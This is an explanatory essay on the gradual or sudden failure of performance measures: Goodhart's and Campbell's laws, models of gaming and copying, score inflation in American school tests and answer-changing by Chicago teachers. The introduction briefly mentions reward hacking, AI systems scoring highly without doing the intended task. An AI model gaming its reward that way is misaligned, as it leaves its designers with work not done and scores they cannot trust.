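# Gradual and Sudden Failure of Performance Measures: School Tests, Soviet Output Plans, Police Statistics and AI Systems

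## How a measure can fail gradually or suddenly

A performance measure is a number that an institution uses to judge work whose real value it cannot easily observe. Education ministries judge schools by test scores, Soviet planners judged factories by reported output, and police chiefs judge districts by counts of recorded crime. Such a number can work quite well as long as nothing depends on it. Once somebody's pay, career or reputation does, people have a reason to make the number look better, and some ways of doing that do nothing for the schooling, goods or safety it was meant to measure. Social scientists have written about this problem for well over half a century. Computer scientists now see it in AI systems that score highly without doing the task their designers intended, and they call it reward hacking.

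A father who thinks his daughter reads too little offers her two pounds for every book she finishes over the summer and pins a list of them to the fridge. The list is the measure, sometimes called a proxy, and it stands for the goal, which is that she read more. For a few weeks a longer list does mean more reading. Then she notices that a thirty-page picture book earns as much as a novel, which the rules allow, and later that she can watch the film and falsely list the novel as read. Both are gaming, which means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. By August she may read less in a week when she lists six new titles than in a week when she lists one. This is proxy collapse, the point at which a better result on the measure no longer indicates more of the goal, or indicates less of it.

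Gaming can go on for a long time without proxy collapse. If the girl adds one picture book a week to her novels, the list overstates her reading but still rises and falls with it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, also describe the failure as a matter of degree. They say a metric can improve a system up to a point, beyond which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

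A measure can fail gradually or suddenly. A child paid for each book she lists as read might pad the list a little at two pounds a book, more at three and a lot at five. Or she might keep it honestly at any of those prices until a friend mentions that she could watch the film instead. The difference matters to anyone who runs an institution. If gaming grows in step with the reward, a trial with a small reward gives fair warning of what a large one will bring, and reducing the reward reduces the gaming. If gaming starts suddenly at some threshold, the trial may show no gaming and still be very weak evidence of what a larger reward will bring.

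### What Campbell and Goodhart claimed

Two "laws" from the 1970s dominate writing on the subject. The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at his while considering how governments evaluate their social programmes. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted the corruption of the indicator and the corruption of the work it measures as two separate laws.

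Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his better comparisons came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used census figures for political decisions.

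Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed the problem in measures of the money supply. In the early 1970s, as he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks wanted to reduce inflation and looked for an intermediate target they could steer. Each tended to pick the measure of the money stock that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them in any case, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had picked.

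At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper there on British monetary management. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and has said he based it on only limited observation. The best-known version now is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

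Strathern's wording is the most sweeping. Taken literally, it means that a measure fails completely as soon as it becomes a target. Goodhart's "collapse" also sounds sudden, though "tend to" softens much of that impression. Campbell's "the more … the more" suggests a steady worsening, but it would also fit a measure that works for a long time and then fails suddenly. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart said how fast a measure fails, or at what level of pressure.

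One British breakdown of this kind can be dated unusually precisely. Britain changed its system of monetary control in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his Sydney paper, called the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, Graham Hacche fitted equations relating the public's money holdings to income, prices and interest rates, using data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. He then used them to predict the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad definition of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine quarters out of ten, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, the narrow definition, only two of the ten errors were that large.

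Hacche considered that his equations might have been faulty from the start, but he mostly blamed the reform, which was in operation by September 1971. It ended the big banks' agreements on interest rates and the ceilings on their lending, and the banks began to compete for large deposits. A few years earlier, a reviewer of the same literature had found that changes in these relations were "slow rather than sudden". Hacche called the new shift significant and "somewhat sudden". The evidence is mixed, though, since the equation for households' broad money worked well until early 1973 and then became increasingly inaccurate.

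The shift that Hacche described is an odd founding case for a law about pressure, because it followed a change in the rules for banks and could have happened without anyone cheating. Steele (1999) notes in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

### A model with a fixed cost

A small piece of algebra makes it easier to see when gaming should creep and when it should leap. Suppose an actor (a teacher, a factory manager, the girl with the list) gains b for each unit added to the measure. This b is the incentive strength: how much the actor gains or loses when the measure changes. The actor chooses an amount of gaming, g, which costs g²/(2k), where k stands for how easy gaming is. The net gain is

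bg − g²/(2k).

An additional unit of gaming earns the actor b at a marginal cost of g/k. The actor games more until the two are equal, at g = kb, so doubling the incentive doubles the gaming. The measure does not fail suddenly at any value of b. Any marginal cost that starts at zero and rises steadily gives a similarly smooth response.

The actor may also bear a fixed cost F for gaming at all, such as the risk of dismissal, a bad conscience or the effort of finding a method. Substituting g = kb into the net gain gives kb²/2, the most the actor can gain before subtracting F, so gaming is worthwhile only if kb²/2 > F. The results for k = 1 and F = 2 are as follows.

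| Incentive b | Gaming with no fixed cost | Gain before the fixed cost | Gaming when F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

At b = 2 the gain exactly matches the cost, and just beyond it g jumps from 0 to 2. This actor therefore games either not at all or by at least 2. Where fixed costs matter, investigators should find many clean actors and some heavy gamers in the records, with few in between.

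It also matters whether F applies every time the actor games the measure or only the first time. The risk of dismissal recurs, but the evening spent working out a method does not, and perhaps neither does the discomfort of a first breach of conscience. If F applies only the first time, an actor who has already started gaming has no reason to stop when the incentive weakens. If b falls from 3 back to 1, that actor still games by 1 unit, while a newcomer under the same incentive would not game at all.

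So far there is one actor. Real institutions have hundreds, with different consciences and different fears. Spread F evenly from 0 to 8 across a large group, keep k = 1, and everyone whose F lies below b²/2 will game. That is a share of b²/16:

- at b = 1, about 6% of the group
- at b = 2, 25%
- at b = 3, about 56%
- at b = 4, everyone.

Each of these people went from no gaming to a good deal of it in a single step, yet the total is a smooth curve. A district-wide average that rises gradually with the stakes is therefore poor evidence that individuals began gaming gradually.

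The same numbers bear on proxy collapse, because uneven gaming upsets the ranking of actors. If all actors added an equal amount, the measure would overstate everyone's work but still rank them correctly, provided that gaming did not reduce the real work. At b = 3, about 56% of the group add 3 units and the rest add none, so an honest actor who does 2 units more real work than a gaming actor scores 1 unit lower. At b = 4, everyone adds 4 units and the ranking is correct again, though the scores are far too high. Comparisons between actors may be least reliable when only part of the group is gaming the measure.

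Gaming can appear without any change in pressure. Suppose b stays at 3 and F at 2, and gaming is hard, with k = 0.1. The most the actor could gain from gaming is 0.1 × 9/2 = 0.45, which is less than the fixed cost of 2, so the actor doesn't game. Then someone finds a loophole, an easy way to raise the measure without serving the goal, and k rises to 1. The gain is now 4.5, and g jumps from 0 to 3. Watching the size of the bonuses would have given no warning. With no fixed cost, gaming would still have risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3, but there would have been some gaming beforehand for an auditor to find.

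### Copying

Unlike the actors in that group, colleagues seldom decide separately. A clerk who alters records alone takes a larger risk than one whose whole office does it, probably feels worse about it, and has to work out the method without help. If the risk, guilt and effort of starting to game the measure fall for each actor as others take it up, each actor who starts makes others more likely to start.

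The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modelled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using a riot as his example. The risk of joining a riot falls as it grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person in a large crowd. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter, because nobody is willing to be the second. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

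In each round, the proportion of people taking part equals the proportion whose thresholds are at or below the previous round's level of participation, and the process settles when participation stops changing. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A trivial difference in the mixture of people had a huge effect, which he could explain mathematically but said had no obvious sociological explanation.

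He suggested strikes, voting, migration and the adoption of new techniques as other applications. He did not list gaming, but it fits easily into the fixed-cost model. Let each actor's cost fall by 0.07 for every percentage point of the group that is already gaming. If the costs start out evenly spread from 0 to 8, this copying makes the curve much steeper but doesn't make it jump. Half the group is gaming at b = 1, and everybody is soon after b = 1.4. Some actors have costs near zero, so gaming starts at the lowest incentives and builds from there. Suppose instead that costs run from 2 to 8, so that nobody's cost is near zero.

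| Incentive b | Costs 0 to 8, no copying | Costs 2 to 8, no copying | Costs 2 to 8, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 | 28% | 3% | 100% |
| 3 | 56% | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without copying, the share in the 2-to-8 group rises smoothly between b = 2 and b = 4. With copying, it jumps from 0 to 100% as b passes 2. When costs are evenly spread, as here, whether the change is gradual or sudden depends on how strongly people influence one another compared with how much they differ. Full participation by colleagues lowers each actor's cost by 7 points, which is more than the 6-point gap between the most and least willing actors in the 2-to-8 group but less than the 8-point gap in the first group.

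The jump is in the group's final state, which takes time to reach. At b = 2.1, only 3% game the measure in the first round, 7% in the second and 12% in the third. Half the group is gaming it by the eighth round, and everyone is by the twelfth. That takes twelve weeks if a round is a week, but twelve years if a round is an annual test, and anyone living through those twelve years would call the change gradual. "Sudden" can mean a large response to a small change in pressure, or it can mean happening quickly, and a case may be sudden in one sense but not the other.

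Copying also makes gaming hard to reverse. In the table's last column, where everyone games, even the most reluctant actor's cost has fallen from 8 to 1 because colleagues are gaming too, and gaming remains worthwhile until b drops below about 1.4. When b is between 1.4 and 2, the group can end up with nobody gaming or everybody gaming, depending on how many gamed at the start. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time, made it his main finding that one set of preferences can have several stable outcomes.

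Chance matters too. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain exactly one starter and nobody with a threshold of 1. So slightly over half of them produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city's mix of thresholds. If gaming spreads in this way, it can be widespread in one school and absent from the school across the road, even if the two staffs are equally honest.

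The people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the sharp rule with a probability, so that people sometimes joined too early, held back too long or dropped out again. In their simulations, a small amount of this noise made outcomes easier to predict, because people who joined too early bridged the gaps at which Granovetter's cascades stall. Noise could also set off a cascade in a group that had no natural starter, and both effects grew with the size of the group. These results come from simulated people, and Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test. If the results carry over to gaming, a large organisation where people readily copy each other should not rely on everyone's reluctance to go first, because someone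 will eventually do it in a panic or by mistake.

### Onset and exposure

The public usually learns about gaming from a scandal, when an inspector's report appears or a newspaper prints a whistleblower's documents, and a measure that looked sound is suddenly discredited. This exposure may come years after the onset, the period in which gaming starts and spreads, and the onset may have been gradual, sudden or some mix of the two. The girl's father finds out in a single conversation, when he asks how the novel ended and she describes the film, but she had been padding the list since June.

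Gaming may well be exposed late and all at once. If each person who games a measure has a 1% chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance that at least one is discovered that year is about 11% when 12 people are gaming and about 63% when 100 are. The first discovery then prompts auditors to check everyone else, so cases that began years apart surface within months of each other. Overseers may add to the delay. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and so may not act when they see people manipulating the result.

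The dates in press coverage are therefore nearly useless for telling gradual from sudden failure. Telling them apart requires three other things, and few cases have all three.

A case has to include variation in incentive strength. A district with one bonus scheme that never changed gives a single data point, which fits a curve of any shape. Places that raised the stakes in steps are more useful, as are neighbours who faced different stakes under the same measure. A pass line, a cut-off at which the reward or penalty changes abruptly, can also provide variation, because a small gain matters a great deal just below the line and not at all far below it. Some incentives are harder to interpret because they affect later years. Under the ratchet effect, for instance, a factory that beats its target gets a higher one next time, so a manager may gain by reporting less. Whatever the source of variation,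 records on individual actors are much more useful than averages, which smooth out the jumps.

The next evidence to collect is the dates when the stakes changed, when the rules changed, and when a particular method first appeared in the records. Hacche could say something definite about 1971 because he knew the month of the reform and had eight years of data from before it. If the authorities had also raised the stakes that September, no equation could have separated the two causes. Reforms often introduce a new reward and a new way of recording on the same day, and then either change could explain a jump in the figures.

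The third requirement is an independent check, a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward, such as a low-stakes test or a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. The gap between the two measures is the best available estimate of g. A gap that widens as the stakes rise suggests gradual growth. If the gap appears within months of a rule change while the stakes stay the same, a loophole is more likely. Both interpretations require some knowledge of the check itself, because two measures of the same goal can also diverge for harmless reasons, such as covering different people or asking different questions.

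An independent check can also become unreliable. Campbell expected opinion surveys to become corrupted like other indicators if governments used them to judge local services. He foresaw campaigns to influence the answers and something close to ballot-box stuffing.

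## Test preparation and inflated scores in American schools

Many American states have had two tests of the same subject at the same time, one that matters a great deal to schools and one that hardly matters to them. The second test is an independent check on the first, which makes American schools a good place to study how quickly a measure fails. Gains on the first test that do not appear on the second are called score inflation.

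Test designers knew of the risk before Campbell wrote his law. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a leading figure in the early development of standardised achievement tests, warned that "widespread and continued use" of a test would weaken the relation between its scores and the learning they stood for, because teachers would make the tested behaviour their real objective. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, points out in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) that very little depended on the scores when Lindquist was writing. The pressure to raise scores has since increased in stages. Minimum-competency tests spread in the 1970s, states such as Kentucky began rewarding and punishing schools in the 1990s, a federal law of 2002 made a version of that system nearly universal, and many states later began judging individual teachers by their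 pupils' scores.

### How a predictable test inflates scores

Suppose a maths syllabus contains 100 equally important skills and the yearly test covers 40 of them. Pupils know 20 of the tested skills and 30 of the others, so they score 50%, which is also the share of the syllabus they know. Their teachers then notice from past papers that the same 40 skills come up every year, and spend more lesson time on them. After a while pupils know 30 of the tested skills and 20 of the others, so they score 75% even though they still know only 50 skills.

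Now the district buys a different test, which also covers 40 skills. If its publisher chose them without regard to the old test, about 16 were also on the old test and 24 were not. Pupils know three-quarters of the 16 and a third of the 24, or 20 of the 40, so the score falls to 50% in a single year. Teachers work out what the new test covers and shift their lessons again to match it, and the score climbs back to 75%. If pupils took the old test at that point, they would score only 50%.

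| Stage | Skills known, out of 100 | Score on the test in use | Score on the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teachers adapt | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| After adapting to the old test | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| New test arrives | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| After adapting to the new test | 50 | 75% | 50% |

The scores rise, fall sharply and recover while pupils know the same amount of maths. Scores can also rise while pupils' knowledge declines. Suppose teachers drill the tested skills until pupils know 36 of the 40, but the drilling takes so much time that pupils lose 20 of the untested skills they knew. The score rises from 50% to 90%, while the total number of skills pupils know falls from 50 to 46.

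A teacher who drops a trivial topic to make room for an important, tested one is doing a good job. Koretz calls this shift in teaching time reallocation, and he objects to it only when teachers neglect untested material that people assume the scores cover. He uses the term coaching for preparation aimed at incidental features of a test, such as the layout of its questions or the details of its marking scheme. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorising the most common whole-number right triangles, such as 3:4:5, to answer questions on Pythagoras' theorem. A pupil who does so can get the mark without knowing the theorem. Reallocation can make scores misleading about the whole subject even when they are accurate for each tested skill. Coaching makes them inaccurate for the tested skills as well.

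Test preparation can inflate scores when teachers can predict what will be on the test, and often they can. Koretz, Holcombe and Jennings examined the maths tests that New York and Massachusetts gave between 2006 and 2008. Over those three years, New York's eighth-grade test (for pupils of about 13) covered only 58% of the standards, the official list of things pupils should learn, while the Massachusetts test covered 90%. In New York, one eighth-grade algebra standard was tested six times in four years and another was never tested, although the curriculum gave no hint that one mattered more. The state's tests included 12 questions about percentages in five years, and 11 of them took one of two forms. Four of five questions on scientific notation required pupils to pick the largest of four numbers written as powers of ten. Pupils could answer these by looking for the biggest raised number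 and, in a tie, the biggest number in front, without knowing what an exponent is.

Test makers repeat similar questions because new kinds cost more to write, teachers and parents protest at surprises, and similar questions make results easier to compare from year to year. But Koretz cites a 2014 study by Jennings and Bearak, who found that pupils improved more on material that had carried more weight in earlier years' tests. That is roughly what would happen if teachers reallocated time to that material, though some of the extra learning may have been worthwhile.

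A new test is hard to game because nobody yet knows which kinds of questions tend to appear, and each year's paper makes it easier. In the fixed-cost model, k rises while b stays constant. This suggests that scores should rise with years of exposure even if the incentive never changes, and level off once teachers have little untested material left to cut.

### The district that changed its test

The first empirical study of score inflation, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), followed a school district through a change of tests. The researchers promised not to identify the district, which they described as large, urban and poor. In the typical school they sampled, three-quarters of third-graders (aged eight or nine) received free lunches. The district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers and made each school's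 median result public. It used one test until the spring of 1986 and a different one from 1987.

The scores were grade equivalents, in which 3.7 was the national median for third-graders tested in spring and each 0.1 represented a month of schooling. In 1990 the researchers gave the abandoned test to 840 pupils in randomly chosen classrooms in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score.

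| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | not given | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In maths the pattern is very close to the invented example. Scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and were back at the old level by 1990, but by then the same schools had dropped about four months on the old test. *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (Barker, 2019), a magazine interview with Koretz, puts the drop on the old test at half a year, but that is nearer to another of the 1991 results. The old test's norms, the national results that define an average score, were seven years older than the new test's. When the researchers rescored the 1990 old-test papers against up-to-date norms, the median school scored 3.7, about six months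 below its result on the new test.

Pupils may do badly on a test that doesn't count because they don't try. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same type and content, a few weeks after the official sitting. The two results differed by no more than one month in grade equivalents, or two percentile points. Low effort on the second test, or earlier drilling on the exact questions in the first, should have lowered the second result. The researchers admitted that extra practice could have raised it and hidden the drop, but the three effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects.

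They made two further comparisons. In the first, they wrote their own test to match the new test's content, including some open-ended questions, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on this test than on the district's. In the second, they compared about 750 pupils' scores on the old and new tests. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and at the 51st on the old one.

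In the 1990 maths results, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Five others scored slightly higher on the old test. Part of this spread comes from the new test's scale, which stretched high scores, but the published medians could have badly misled a parent choosing between schools.

The reading scores do not fit the theory well. They fell by eight months in 1987 and hardly recovered, even though the same teachers were presumably under the same pressure. By 1990, results on the old test had also dropped by four months. Perhaps the schools had known how to prepare pupils for the old reading test and never learned to do so for the new one, or perhaps their pupils had become worse readers. The median school did about equally well on the two reading tests in 1990, once the researchers had allowed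 for the norms, so there was little inflation on the new test.

The study gives better evidence than almost any later work on how quickly maths scores changed, because it has a score for every year from 1986 to 1990. Scores fell within one year, and much of the recovery came between the new test's first and second sittings. A different set of children sat the test each spring, so the quick recovery came from something the schools had learned. The researchers mention no change in the consequences of the test in 1987, and on that evidence the rise followed exposure to the test rather than growing stakes.

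The new test's tougher norms caused part of the fall in 1987, perhaps a month or two of it. The old test was not given again until 1990, so the study measured the gap in that year but not in 1988 or 1989. Some of the quick rise may not have been inflation, if pupils scored lower than they should have in 1987 because the test was new to them.

### State tests and the national assessment

Other researchers used an existing check, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. Its results cannot be traced to a particular school, so no teacher gains much by preparing a class for it. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call it low-stakes but not no-stakes, since states care how they look on it.

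Kentucky offers the clearest comparison. In the early 1990s it began to reward and punish schools according to their scores on a new state test, which consisted mostly of written answers and practical tasks. The legislature required the test to follow the same content framework as the NAEP, a national test, so differences in content are a weak explanation for the different results. Koretz reports that within two years, fourth-graders' reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but had not risen at all on the NAEP. After three years, maths gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on the NAEP.

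Pupils can learn more overall even when scores on the rewarded test rise four times as much as scores on a broader one. In the 100-skill example, teachers could raise the rewarded score from 50% to 70% by teaching eight more of the tested skills and three fewer of the untested ones. Pupils would know five more skills than before, and their score on a test that sampled all 100 evenly would rise by five points, compared with 20 on the rewarded test. The maths results look something like this, and the reading results look more like proxy collapse.

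*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for their schools' first gains than any improvement in knowledge or skills. According to Barker, about 40% said they had put a great deal of effort into matching their teaching to the test. It is hard to say whether the inflation came from the rewards or from exposure to an unfamiliar test, because Kentucky introduced both together.

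Texas had the best-known testing programme of the 1990s, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), on which scores rose sharply. In a few schools, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues noticed that TAAS scores had an unusual relation to scores on the researchers' own tests. This led them to examine statewide results in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Texan fourth-graders had improved more than the rest of the country on the NAEP maths test, but less than they had on the TAAS. The gap between white and minority pupils appeared small and closing fast on the TAAS, but large and growing slightly on the NAEP. The paper came out two weeks before a presidential election and, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out, seemed to contradict another RAND team that had recently praised Texas for its NAEP gains.

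Both teams could be partly right, since test scores can exaggerate real progress. The economist Brian Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) used results on individual questions to investigate what the extra gain consisted of. It compared state tests with the NAEP in several states and found considerable inflation, even where the testing systems were quite different. In Texas, features such as the NAEP's open-ended questions or its use of calculators and rulers did not explain the gap. Differences in the skills and question formats that the two tests covered did explain the fourth-graders' extra gains on the TAAS, as expected if teachers had moved their lessons towards the test. These differences could not explain the trend among eighth-graders, which may reflect greater effort on the test that counted, cheating, or a kind of preparation that Jacob's categories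 missed.

These comparisons measure the size of inflation much better than they show how it grew. Koretz told Barker that several American studies put gains on high-stakes tests at three to six times what they should be. But most such studies compare only how much scores on each test changed between two dates. If a state's gains over three years were four times too large, the ratio would be the same whether the inflation built up steadily, came entirely in the first year or came mostly in the last. Kentucky has figures at two years and at three, but for different subjects.

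### Phelps and the case for cheating

Richard Phelps, a long-standing critic of this research, believes the researchers have blamed the wrong cause for inflated scores. His argument starts from a scandal in 1987, when John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, asked how his low-achieving state could keep scoring above the national average and discovered that every other state was too. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Old norms explain some of it, since pupils can all beat an average that a test publisher calculated years earlier, but Cannell mostly blamed dishonest teachers and administrators and lax test security.

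Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that Koretz and his colleagues ignored the main causes Cannell suspected and blamed high stakes instead. All but one of the tests Cannell found inflated had low stakes by the usual modern definition, under which a test has high stakes if a law or regulation attaches consequences to its scores. School districts bought these tests, stored them and gave them to pupils with nobody watching. South Carolina sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and sent in outside supervisors, but its pupils' impressive scores came from a commercial test that teachers could read beforehand. Eight of the ten states that Phelps classed as having tight security had a high-stakes test, against four of the 19 with lax security. On this view, high stakes lead to tighter security, which prevents inflation.

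Phelps backed this with a regression on 20 states, which he admits is crude. Low-achieving states had the most inflation on his measure, and states with a high-stakes test had about six points less than others, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The regression is weak evidence. Phelps estimated inflation by subtracting each state's advantage on the NAEP from its commercial test scores, then used the NAEP score to predict that estimate, which builds in some of the negative relation he found between achievement and inflation. His stakes variable records whether a state had a high-stakes test of any kind, not whether the inflated test was one. Tighter security had no detectable effect, and its estimated sign was the opposite of the one his theory requires. As Phelps acknowledges, Cannell's reports contain no scores for the guarded tests, so they can't show whether those scores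 were inflated.

Phelps's criticisms of the 1991 study are stronger. Koretz and colleagues presented it at a conference as preliminary work and have never named the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat the study or compare the contents of the two tests. Phelps also doubts that the official test had real stakes, because pupils did just as well on a parallel form that didn't count. But the pressure was on the teachers, and an eight-year-old may try equally hard on both tests even if her school worries about only one of them.

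The same check provides evidence against cheating. If teachers had leaked the questions, allowed extra time or corrected the answers afterwards, official scores should have been well above those on the researchers' version, but they were practically the same. However, 135 pupils is a small sample, and those pupils scored higher than was typical of the district. The check could have missed cheating confined to a handful of schools, perhaps those with the gaps of a year or more.

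Phelps's remaining objection is about what the tests are for. He sees no reason why tests from different publishers should agree, and he lists topics that one state teaches in the third grade and another doesn't. He thinks teachers who follow the official curriculum are doing their job and that the public would be happy with any coherent curriculum. Koretz replies with the example of an employer near Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The employer would expect the same maths from all of them, whatever each place's standards said.

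If the goal is for children to learn the written curriculum, some of what Koretz counts as inflation is success. But a test covers only part of the curriculum, and Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argued that matching a test to the curriculum does not protect it from score inflation. Kentucky is hard to explain on Phelps's account, because the state test and the NAEP were supposed to cover the same material. Phelps recommends new questions every year, but this does not solve the problem by itself. New York published all its questions after using them once, then kept asking nearly the same ones.

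The profession has mostly agreed with Koretz. In the latest edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Ho and Polikoff treat score inflation as a common response to test-based accountability. They credit Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing convincingly that evidence that a test is sound when the stakes are low is not enough once the stakes are high.

### Exposure and stakes

Phelps is right that the 1991 district put little formal pressure on anyone. Koretz later called its system tame by modern standards, with no bonuses and no threats to close schools, only "publicity and jawboning". Koretz does not think this matters, because teachers who believe that scores are what counts will act on that belief. Phelps agrees that a slight temptation is enough but disagrees about what the tempted person does. If half a year of score inflation can appear under such mild pressure, stronger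 pressure may produce more.

A rough comparison suggests that higher stakes may inflate scores more. In the 1991 district, the gap between the 67th and 51st percentiles is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and it had appeared by the fourth time the district gave the new test. In Kentucky, where schools faced financial rewards and sanctions, the reading gap was about 0.75 of a standard deviation after two years. But the subjects and types of test differed, and Kentucky's figure compares gains while the district's compares levels, so these two figures are weak evidence that inflation rises with the stakes.

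Differences between schools are a second source of evidence. Koretz says that low-scoring schools face more pressure because they have further to go, and his later research has found that inflation varies systematically with the kinds of pupils and schools. In 1991, however, he and his colleagues found that the drop on the old test had no appreciable relation to a school's poverty or its share of minority pupils. Schools in that district faced publicity but no targets, so the result is at least consistent with the idea that inflation is greater where pressure is greater.

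To separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of exposure to the test, researchers would need to study places that raised the stakes without changing the test. Even then, official stakes are a poor guide to how strong the incentives are. Ho and Polikoff describe how politicians have repeatedly announced severe requirements and then softened them, beginning with the graduation tests of the 1970s.

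Researchers also need permission for these studies, and Koretz remarks that policymakers usually have no incentive to make them possible. In 1991 many districts refused to take part, and one that had agreed withdrew a few weeks before testing because its officials feared political damage if the district was identified.

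## Teachers who changed answers and marks in Chicago, Atlanta and New York

In 1996 Chicago began to punish poor results on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which its schools had given for years. The stakes rose while the test stayed much the same, which came close to the experiment that research on score inflation had lacked. Some teachers and administrators responded by cheating. They could change pupils' answers, tell pupils what to write, or teach from a copy of the test obtained in advance. Changing answers teaches pupils nothing, whereas coaching may teach them a little.

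In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt showed how to detect such cheating from the answers alone. They had every answer that pupils in the third to seventh grades gave between 1993 and 2000 on one reading test and three maths tests a year, all multiple choice. Schools received the papers a week or two before the test. Afterwards, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave anyone who wanted to change an answer a legitimate reason to handle the sheets with an eraser.

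### How to find a cheating class

Jacob and Levitt began with scores. If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers this spring, their scores leap. Next spring they sit the test with other teachers and without the help, so they appear to have learned almost nothing in between. Pupils who had an excellent teacher should keep much of what they gained. For each subject, grade and year, Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and then ranked the same pupils' gains a year later. They combined the two ranks as

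(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.05 next year scores about 1.8. A class with a good teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, which gives about 1.15. An ordinary class that ranks 0.5 both times scores 0.5. Squaring the ranks gives extra weight to extreme rises and falls.

Next they looked for odd patterns in the answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same few consecutive questions on many pupils' sheets. For every pupil and question, they estimated the chance of each possible answer from the choices of similar pupils elsewhere in the city. They then searched each class for the run of identical answers that was least likely to have arisen by chance. A pupil with a 30% chance of giving each answer in a run of five will produce the whole run about once in 400 attempts, and two such pupils will both produce it about once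 in 170,000. Many of the most suspicious runs contained wrong answers.

Three other measures could catch teachers who cheated more carefully. The first is how closely the pupils' answers agree across the whole test. The second is whether that agreement is much higher on some questions than on others, as it would be if a teacher had corrected only a few. The third compares pupils with others in the city with the same total mark, and picks out classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

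Jacob and Levitt's working paper, also called *Rotten Apples* (2002), describes a class where they suspected cheating. More than half the pupils gave the same nine answers in a row towards the end of the test. The class had gained 1.7 grade equivalents in a year, compared with a normal gain of 1, and lost ground the year after. The few pupils who did not share the run of answers made ordinary gains in both years.

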